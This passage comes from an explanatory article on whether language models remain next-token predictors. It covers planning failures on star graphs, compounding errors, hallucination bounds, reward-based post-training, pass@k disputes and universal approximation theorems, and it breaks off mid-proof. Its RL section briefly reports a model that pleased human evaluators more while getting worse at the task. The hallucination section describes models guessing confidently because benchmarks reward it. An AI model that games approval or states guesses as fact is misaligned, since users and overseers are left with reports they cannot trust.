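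That leaves the first node, which is very hard to learn alone. The network has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and one wrong step usually makes the answer no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search, with no signal that a nearly correct one was close. Networks trained on the first node alone failed in the same way, which suggests that the shortcut causes this failure by removing the intermediate steps from the training signal.

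The table gives results for GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. Arm lengths include the central node.

| Graph | Guessing an arm | Standard training | Reversed answers | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes long | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes long | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes long | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
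| 2 arms, 20 nodes long | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

After standard training, the network did no better than picking an arm at random. A small transformer and a Mamba model trained from scratch did about as badly. To check that the shortcut was responsible, Bachmann and Nagarajan started the networks on a randomly chosen arm. On these graphs, the networks followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

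The first repair is to write the training answers backwards, from the goal to the start. Each step then has only one possible continuation, and all three networks learned the task almost perfectly. The second, teacherless training, replaces the answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the network must predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked for GPT-2 Large on most of the graphs, but the task became too hard to learn when the arms were long, and the networks trained from scratch almost always failed.

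Other training methods also solve the task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains networks to also predict their own next internal state, and reports accuracy close to 100% on every star shape tested. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues let a network run several steps ahead internally at chosen positions and train those steps on the tokens that actually follow. Their method substantially outperformed ordinary next-token training on mazes and Sudoku.

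It is unclear how much this failure affects large language models. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the star task an extreme case. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they accept that such a model might succeed if its earlier training included worked path-finding examples. On three-digit addition, both repairs only made learning faster.

More examples of the same kind would not remove the shortcut, so this error comes from the training method. But training on reversed answers works, even though it also uses next-token prediction with teacher forcing. The objective therefore causes the failure only when the answer puts the hardest decision first. Reordering the answers in the training data can fix it, if someone knows a better order.

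### Plot twists and new ideas

There is no obvious better order for training a model on a novel. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent acting under orders. The writer has to decide that Bob is a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model in training is given the text of the betrayal, so it can learn to predict the explanation that follows without learning to plan it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained only on stories would write arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them.

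They did not test this. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, plans rhymes, so a next-token format doesn't prevent planning over at least one line.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies the question using small artificial tasks whose answers can be scored. Some tasks require a network to find new connections in a web of facts, as wordplay and analogies do. Others require it to construct new patterns, as someone does when inventing a maths problem. Each task has many acceptable answers, but producing a good one requires a plan before the first token. Networks trained on next-token prediction planned ahead poorly and memorised too much. Teacherless training and diffusion models, which refine many tokens together, gave more varied and original answers.

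The researchers also tried adding random noise to the input instead of sampling output tokens at random. This "seed-conditioning" worked as well as ordinary temperature sampling, and sometimes better. A plausible reason is that a random choice made at the start can guide the whole answer, whereas temperature sampling makes a new random choice at every token.

These tasks show that changing the training objective can improve originality when the whole output depends on a hidden early choice. Because the tasks are abstractions, the results are not evidence that a large language model's stories must be unoriginal. It is not yet known how far scale or post-training would close the gap on real creative work.

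### Do errors compound?

A network that fails the star task makes its mistake at the first node and then follows the wrong arm perfectly. A better-known criticism concerns mistakes that build up during generation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is:

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the probability of an answer with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens, 13% for 200 and about 0.004% for 1,000. On this view, long answers are almost certain to go wrong.

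Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the argument is about generation and assumes training has already produced a good predictor. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Software that checks an answer, backs up and tries again can correct the mistakes of a model with a small error rate at every step, but it cannot extract a plan the model never learned.

The multiplication is correct if e is the chance of a wrong token when all earlier tokens are correct. The argument also depends on e staying about the same throughout the text and on one wrong token making the answer wrong, whatever tokens follow.

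*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first. It argues that most tokens are nearly certain given the grammar and the preceding text, and that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens where the answer could go in different directions. If there are k key tokens with an error rate of e_key, and the other tokens have a much lower rate, e_other, the probability of no error is:

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

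Concentrating errors in a few key tokens helps a long answer only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer's length. If a 200-token answer has ten key tokens with an error rate of 20% and the rest are certain, the average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a perfect answer is 11%, compared with 13% if the errors were spread evenly. If a 2,000-token answer also has only ten key tokens, its chance is still 11%, whereas LeCun's formula gives about two in a billion. A long proof presumably has more key tokens than a short one, so its risk does grow, but more slowly than its length if many of the extra tokens are routine.

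The error rate can also be very small. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a network the correct first node in star graphs and let it generate the rest of the path without help. The chance of a perfect path fell exponentially with length, as the formula predicts, but remained very high even for paths of 40 nodes.

Longer answers can even be more reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters by first writing a few hundred tokens in which it spells out the word and checks each letter. If each token had an independent error probability of e = 0.01, a 300-token chain would be free of errors only 5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's mistake probably has more to do with the input than with the training objective,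 because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

The second assumption, that errors are irreversible, is true only in a narrow sense. A standard generation loop never deletes a token, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. But the model can write that the previous step was wrong and redo it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such corrections as routine in current models and notes that these models' answers often stay coherent over several pages.

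Models do not always correct their errors, though. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did not change course more often when they were more uncertain, so their changes of course were not a dependable response to uncertainty.

An error can also make later errors more likely, because it stays in the text from which the model continues. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple equation in which each earlier error adds to the risk at the current step. With a starting risk of 1% and an added effect of 0.05 per error, the risk at step 50 is about 11%. Nobody has fitted the equation to data, but it shows that if errors are not independent, the outcome can be worse than LeCun concluded as well as better. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) allows for anything from no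 accumulation to total error that grows with the square of the length.

The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on length. The risk arises during generation and falls when better training lowers e, when the model corrects itself, or when other software checks its work. Teacher forcing contributes to the risk, but post-training on whole answers can give a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

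### Facts that appear only once

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, even in short answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The cross-entropy loss explains why a base model would guess. Biographies that say "was born on" nearly always continue with a date, so a model lowers its loss by giving most of the probability to dates. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the best the model can do is spread that probability across the days of the year. Each date gets about 1/365, so the one the sampling loop picks is wrong about 364 times out of 365. The resulting sentence states the date without showing the uncertainty in the probabilities.

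To estimate how often a base model should make factual errors, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of future questions will concern birthdays that the data doesn't contain. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

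The exact bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. For s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples but 8% with a million. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the training text contains no errors. Errors in real text would normally raise the error rate.

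Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result, which relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in telling true statements from false ones. Their test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and uses the model's own probabilities to sort them. The model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test, provided that there are far more possible false statements than true ones and the model's miscalibration, δ, is small. Training tends to keep δ small because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

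None of this depends on producing one token at a time. In a passage headed "Not merely autocomplete", Kalai and colleagues explain that the bound applies to any method of fitting the distribution of text. A model that output whole documents at once would have the same problem with rare birthdays. The errors therefore support the training claim, in the sense that matching text causes them, but they are not evidence that the next-token format is to blame.

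Hallucinations are also not inevitable in a finished system. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by replying "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not apply to this program because it would predict ordinary text poorly. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that good text prediction leads to false statements even under ideal conditions. The later paper adds prompts and the option of not answering.

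Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score 0. An answer with probability p of being right would then have an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9.

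The first guess comes from prediction, and evaluation helps to explain why it survives later training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucinations to both in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*. The evidence for evaluation's role is less direct. The list of benchmarks documents an incentive, but it doesn't measure how much it affects the models or how much a new scoring rule would help.

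A larger network cannot work out an arbitrary birthday that its training data never mentioned. More data helps only if it contains the missing fact, and a search tool can supply the fact without retraining. When neither provides the fact, the remedy is for the model to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says models can do this, although later training has not fully stopped them from guessing.

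## Is a model still a next-token predictor after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Post-training changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so the same sampling loop produces a base model's guess at an unknown birthday and a post-trained model's "I don't know". The model therefore remains a next-token predictor in format at every stage. But post-training can change how developers score the model's output, which affects what its probabilities mean.

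### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

For the Argument article *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in 2026, Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a base model. The model continued the sentence as a history book might, with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model treated those words as more text to continue.

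Instruction fine-tuning is ordinary next-token training on different text. Developers collect examples of requests followed by good responses, and train the model to minimise the same cross-entropy loss as in pre-training. The main difference, according to *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025), is that the loss usually counts only the response tokens. The dataset can be much smaller than the one used for pre-training. FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google, trained on about 250 million tokens of examples after pre-training on 2.49 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many.

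If the fine-tuned model gives "Hayes" a probability of 0.8 after the question about 1880, that is still an estimate of how often the word comes next in texts like the training examples. A fine-tuned model is as much a next-token predictor as a base model, but it predicts a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text.

### Scoring whole responses

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the response itself, and the training code scores the whole response instead of comparing each prediction with the next token in an existing text.

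One kind of score comes from human preferences. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a separate reward model, r, with the loss

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that people preferred, y_l the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Next, developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This rewards what people like, which isn't always what is correct. Dalvi cites a study in which evaluators liked a model's answers more and more while the model got worse at the task.

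Other scores come from answers that software can check. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. A common training method called GRPO has the model write a group of responses to each problem and gives each response an advantage:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Apart from safeguards against large steps, the update for a correct response is an ordinary next-token update multiplied by 1.73, except that the target tokens were generated by the model instead of taken from existing text.

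If all eight responses fail, every score equals the mean, so the group provides no signal. A solution the model finds once in 1,000 attempts would appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict text. In *BOW* (2025), a model reasons before predicting the next word, and it receives more reward the more its reasoning raises the probability of the actual next word. Whether reinforcement learning moves a model away from prediction therefore depends on what the reward measures.

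### Reward minus a penalty

A model that only maximises reward can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers often discourage this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the new one, and E_π is the average over responses y that the new model generates. β sets the penalty for each nat of KL divergence. Dalvi explains that some versions also add a third term, ordinary next-token prediction on the pre-training text.

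The best possible new model multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all responses. To see why this is best, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is lowest when π equals π*, so π* gives the highest value.

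Yudkowsky and Soares have an example on the If Anyone Builds It website that fits this formula. ChatGPT might predict that a dirty joke most likely ends in a swear word, they write, but will often end it another way because OpenAI trained it not to swear. Suppose that the starting model gives the swear word a probability of 0.9 and a clean ending 0.1, that their rewards are 0 and 1, and that β = 0.25:

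- Swear word: 0.9 × exp(0/0.25) = 0.9
- Clean ending: 0.1 × exp(1/0.25) = 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46

The two add up to 6.36. Dividing by this total gives the swear word a probability of about 0.14 and the clean ending about 0.86.

With these probabilities J is 0.46. Leaving the model unchanged would give 0.10. Always choosing the clean ending would give 0.42, which is below 0.46 because the larger penalty would outweigh the extra reward. The probability of the clean ending depends heavily on β. It is only 0.23 at β = 1 but exceeds 0.999 at β = 0.1.

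The formula applies to whole responses, but the chain rule converts it into next-token probabilities. The new probability of a token is its old probability multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the response from there, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A token can therefore become more probable because of the text that tends to follow hundreds of tokens later. Actual training only approximates this solution, and some developers leave out the penalty.

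### What do the new probabilities predict?

Suppose 90% of all existing tellings of the joke ended with the swear word. The starting model's probabilities would match those tellings, with an expected loss of 0.33 nats on the ending. Reinforcement learning would raise the expected loss to 1.78 nats, making the model a much worse predictor of existing text, as intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this steering, as opposed to predicting. Garrin McGoldrick draws a similar contrast between two chess programs, in an article that Stephen Downes quoted on his blog in September 2026. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and learns partly from games it generated through its own exploration. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor.

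The two programs can have the same output format. Dalvi points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, also produces a probability for each possible move. But if grandmasters overlook a move that wins by force, the first program would give it a low probability and the second a high one. A record of grandmaster games is therefore the right test only for the first program's probabilities.

On an opposing reading, the model still predicts text, but from a different source. Suppose a library has 90 tellings of the joke that end in the swear word and 10 that end cleanly. If someone copied the clean ones until each counted 54.6 times, the library would have the equivalent of 546 clean tellings, or 86% of the total. Ordinary next-token training on this library would produce the same probabilities as the reward did, 0.14 for the swear word and 0.86 for the clean ending. The same holds in general,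 because the rewritten objective amounts to bringing the model closer to the distribution π*.

A reader of Piper's article replied that large language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions. *brambleboy's shortform* says that a model still predicts what a hypothetical AI assistant might say, and that this explains hallucinations better than other accounts do. Piper's counterexample is that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request. This doesn't refute the view that the model is still a predictor, because a good predictor would predict surprising text after such a request.

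Someone can imagine a reweighted library for any model, because every function that outputs next-token probabilities perfectly predicts the text it generates itself. This includes the toy transformer that always repeats the first token. Filling the library for McGoldrick's second chess program would require knowing which moves win, not just how grandmasters play. So the opposing reading is consistent, but it leaves out what the reward explains. After reinforcement learning, a model is a next-token predictor only in the weaker sense that it predicts the text in such an imagined library.

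Unlike language models, AlphaZero began reinforcement learning with random weights and no human games. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that starting from random weights would be nearly impossible with language, because there are so many possible responses that random ones would almost never earn a reward. Pre-training supplies plausible responses to start from. A post-trained model could therefore remain very close to its base model, but experiments are needed to determine how close.

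### Calibration and variety

Cross-entropy loss favours calibration, where probabilities match the true frequencies, but a reward for correct answers doesn't. For example, a model might face a set of questions it can't distinguish, with two possible answers, where the first is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. A calibrated model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a right answer earns 1 point, their average rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3. With β at 0.25, the formula then raises the first answer's probability to 0.92, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

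In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. OpenAI had combined several kinds of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Output also becomes less varied. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with a copy they trained on maths problems using GRPO. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, the base model's 16 responses to each problem had 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model's had only 3.2. The trained model consistently began "Alright, I have this problem". It also used "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as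 long.

When training reduces the variety of a model's answers, the model can lose the ability to solve some problems even as its average accuracy improves. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 6% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model could solve only the first. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts is called pass@k, and much of the dispute over reinforcement learning concerns this measure.

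### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers teaches models to solve new problems. They gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each maths problem, coding problem or question about an image. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

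The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The table gives results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
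| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The gains with one attempt were much larger than the losses with 256 attempts. Coverage on MATH500 rose slightly at first, so the narrowing was not uniform. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained by another group solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the base model could solve those 19 and four others. In a block of about 50 coding problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

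One objection is that a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for five of the base model's six problems, after setting aside an ambiguous case, and for four of the trained model's six. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, because a program has to pass several tests. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model is weaker, because it comes from responses to only two problems.

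Lower randomness explains part of the lost coverage. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Their main runs had no KL penalty, which penalizes a model for diverging from the base model. Adding a small one gave similar accuracy on one attempt but much lower coverage on 128, so the penalty doesn't necessarily preserve the base model's coverage.

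Distillation fine-tunes a model with the next-token loss on solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts they were given. In this comparison, distillation extended what the model could solve, whereas reinforcement learning made its existing solutions more frequent.

If that is all reinforcement learning does, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without any training. They raised the probability of every whole response to the power of 4, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. This sharpening is equivalent to the reward formula when the reward is the response's own log-probability and β = 1/3, because p × exp(3 ln p) = p⁴.

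Sharpening whole responses is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose the only possible responses are "ab", with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb", with probability 0.28 each. The first token is then "a" with probability 0.44 and "b" with probability 0.56. Squaring and rescaling these first-token probabilities lowers the probability of "a" to 0.38. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole responses raises it to 0.55, because "ab" is the most likely response.

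No one can calculate the total over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes part of a response, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each. Repeating this many times takes about nine times as many tokens as normal generation. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

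| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, sharpened responses | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Trained with GRPO on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone recovers two thirds of the gain from GRPO, and sharpening recovers 87%, without the same loss of variety. The comparison is less impressive for another model, Phi-3.5-mini, because GRPO barely improved its MATH500 score (from 40.0% to 40.6%).

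Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on harder problems. On MATH-500, sharpening again beat ordinary sampling for three base models, but by only 2 to 4 points, and the trained models still scored much higher. On the 2024 AIME problems, the Qwen3-4B base model scored 9.6% with sharpening and 16.7% when it always took the most probable token, while the trained model scored 23.1%. Sharpening also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition. Making the base model's most likely responses more frequent can therefore account for much of the improvement on easier problems, but not on these harder ones.

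The researchers then looked for the token choices that did matter. They ran the base and trained models on the same text. Wherever the models' most probable next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

| Method on all 120 AIME problems | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
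| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favourite token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. The word "Alright" accounted for about a third of it, but later choices contributed more. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of those later choices. The mixed system also kept more variety than the trained model, solving 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in sharpening, which mostly changes a few clustered points where the base model is uncertain.

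These results support a position between the two sides. The base model could write 96% of a successful solution, so it already had most of the necessary skill. But the other 4% came from choices that the base model would not usually make, and only the trained model's weights contained the information about which token to choose. The experiment also had to run the trained model at every step, so its method can't replace the training.

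*LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* helps explain why the changes might be so concentrated. A model can learn from every token of a training text, whereas a right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information for a whole response. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote about 6,500 tokens per AIME response, and one bit for that many tokens is very little information for teaching a new branch of mathematics. Many such scores could, however, teach a model when to use a method it already knows.

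These findings don't rule out reinforcement learning adding an ability. In the formula, a reward between 0 and 1 with β = 0.25 can make a response at most 54.6 times as probable, so a one-in-a-billion proof would remain extremely rare. With β = 0.01 the limit is about 10⁴³, too high to matter in practice. The harder problem is that training can't reward a solution until the model finds it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. This is plausible in principle, because practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on a hard one from one in 10,000 to one in 50, often enough for some groups of eight attempts to include a success. Yue and colleagues studied open models of up to 32 billion parameters and leave open whether much longer training would eventually surpass the base model.

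## Do universal approximation theorems show that a transformer can do anything?

Universal approximation theorems concern what some network could do if it were large enough and had the right weights, whereas experiments on post-training measure what particular models can do. The theorems show that networks from certain families can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. People on both sides of the dispute over whether language models are "just auto-complete" cite this result.

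### Two arguments from the same fact

*Memetic Judo #3*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, answers people who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined that phrase in 2021 for systems that string words together from statistics, without reference to meaning. The post accepts that language models replicate patterns by probability, but denies that this prevents them from being intelligent. Its argument has five steps:

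1. Humans have general intelligence, and the human brain is a physical system.
2. Some mathematical function or algorithm can approximate the behaviour of any physical system.
3. Some function therefore behaves like a general intelligence.
4. Large enough neural networks can approximate any function.
5. A stochastic parrot could therefore, in principle, be generally intelligent.

One commenter objected that this doesn't follow if "stochastic parrot" means a particular kind of network. A programming language can be too limited for some computations even when the computer it runs on could do them all. Another commenter argued that one of all the possible language models always gives the wisest and most truthful response, and that it too predicts the next token. The reply was that such a model differs from one that predicts tokens from regularities in its training data.

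Zack Davis's *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024) uses the same fact to make neural networks sound less mysterious. The title's long name for deep neural networks is satirical. Davis argues that words such as "training" make people imagine a wild animal that might turn on its owner, when the technique is curve-fitting. He sees no more reason to look for the loss function inside a network than inside a straight line fitted to points. In his description, a famous 2013 system that learned to play Atari games is an older algorithm with its table replaced by a function approximator.

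One reader replied that this was the old fallacy of "just". The reader argued that a tiger is just a set of atoms, a program is just a list of bits, and a dangerous AI system, suitably encoded, is just a position in the decimal digits of pi, but nobody would conclude that the system was harmless. Davis had already conceded part of the point when he wrote that functions are so general that he could not rule out a function approximator that implements an agent. In a later comment on *deep learning is function approximation*, he called the style of his post a rhetorical device that hadn't worked for every reader. Another commenter there complained that the term "function approximator" hides how the network computes the function, which in chess probably involves looking ahead.

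*Memetic Judo #3* infers from universality that language models have great potential, while Davis's readers could easily infer that such models are nothing special. The theorems' exact conditions determine how far they support either inference.

### The classical theorem

In 1989 George Cybenko proved one version of the theorem, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another. Their networks have one hidden layer of m units and compute

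f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

Here x is a list of d numbers, the a's, w's and b's are weights, and σ is the activation function, which every unit applies. The theorem starts from four choices:

- a closed and bounded set of inputs K, such as all lists of d numbers from 0 to 1
- a continuous function g, which assigns a number to each input in K
- a tolerance ε greater than 0
- a continuous activation function σ that approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very large ones

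For any such choices, some number of units m and some set of weights give |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

For each choice of function and tolerance, the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists. A smaller tolerance or a more irregular function may need more units, and there is no upper limit on m. Universality is therefore a property of the whole family of networks rather than of any single network in it.

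In the university lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (2025), Danica Sutherland explains that later mathematicians extended the result to any continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial. Polynomials are excluded because adding units doesn't raise the degree of f. If σ is a cubic, for example, f is a sum of cubics, which is at most a cubic. The requirement that g be continuous is less restrictive than it looks, because a continuous function can closely match one that jumps. For example, a steep ramp matches a jump from 0 to 1 everywhere except in a strip that can be made as narrow as you like.

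### A proof with steps

A simple construction proves a version of the theorem for a single input x between 0 and 1. Suppose g never changes by more than M per unit of x, and let each hidden unit output 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. The thresholds are ε/M apart, starting at 0, which takes M/ε hidden units (rounded up). The first unit's output weight is g(0), and each later unit's output weight is the change in g since the previous threshold.

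For any x, the units with thresholds up to x are on and the rest are off. If the last threshold before x is t_k, the output is

g(0) + (g(t₁) − g(0)) + … + (g(t_k) − g(t_{k−1})) = g(t_k)

All the other terms cancel. Because x is at most ε/M beyond t_k, g(x) differs from g(t_k) by at most M × ε/M = ε.

For g(x) = x² and a tolerance of 0.1, M is 2, so the network needs 20 units with thresholds 0.05 apart. At x = 0.52 it outputs 0.5² = 0.25, and the true value is 0.2704. The largest error is 0.0975, at x = 1, where the network outputs 0.95² = 0.9025.

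Smooth activation functions can approximate these steps. The unit σ(1000(x − 0.5)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), outputs less than 0.0001 at x = 0.49 and more than 0.9999 at x = 0.51. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, combines such units in pairs. One unit raises the output by h at the start of an interval and the other lowers it by h at the end, producing a bump of height h. With one bump per interval, the network is in effect a lookup table for the function, as the chapter points out.

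With two inputs, the intervals become squares, and with d inputs they become d-dimensional cubes. If each cube has side δ, it takes (1/δ)^d of them to cover the inputs:

| Number of inputs | Cubes of side 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 10 | about 10^13 |
| 100 | about 10^130 |

Sutherland describes a network that uses two layers to work out which cube contains the input and a third to output the value stored for that cube. She stresses that any method that handles all continuous functions needs exponentially many numbers in the worst case, because a continuous function can behave differently in every cube.

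### The theorem for transformers

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* that transformers are universal too, even though they seem less flexible than these networks because they apply the same weights at every position and move information between positions only through attention.

Their transformer turns n vectors of d numbers each into n new vectors of the same length. Every layer has two attention heads, each of which works with single numbers, and a feed-forward part with only four hidden units. With trainable position vectors, some stack of these small layers comes within any chosen distance ε of any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Only the number of layers has to grow. The distance between the target f and the transformer g is

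d_p(f, g) = (∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖_p^p dX)^(1/p)

where p is any number from 1 upwards. This adds up the error over all inputs, so the transformer may be badly wrong on a small part of the domain, which the classical theorem doesn't allow. The transformer in the proof also lacks layer normalisation and a mask, so it is closer to BERT than to GPT.

The proof has three main stages. To illustrate them, suppose each token is a single number, with "good" as 0.2, "bad" as 0.3 and "night" as 0.5, and the grid spacing δ is 0.1.

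The first stage uses d/δ + d feed-forward layers (11 in the example) to round every number down to the grid, so that 0.23 becomes 0.2. The later stages then have only a finite number of possible inputs.

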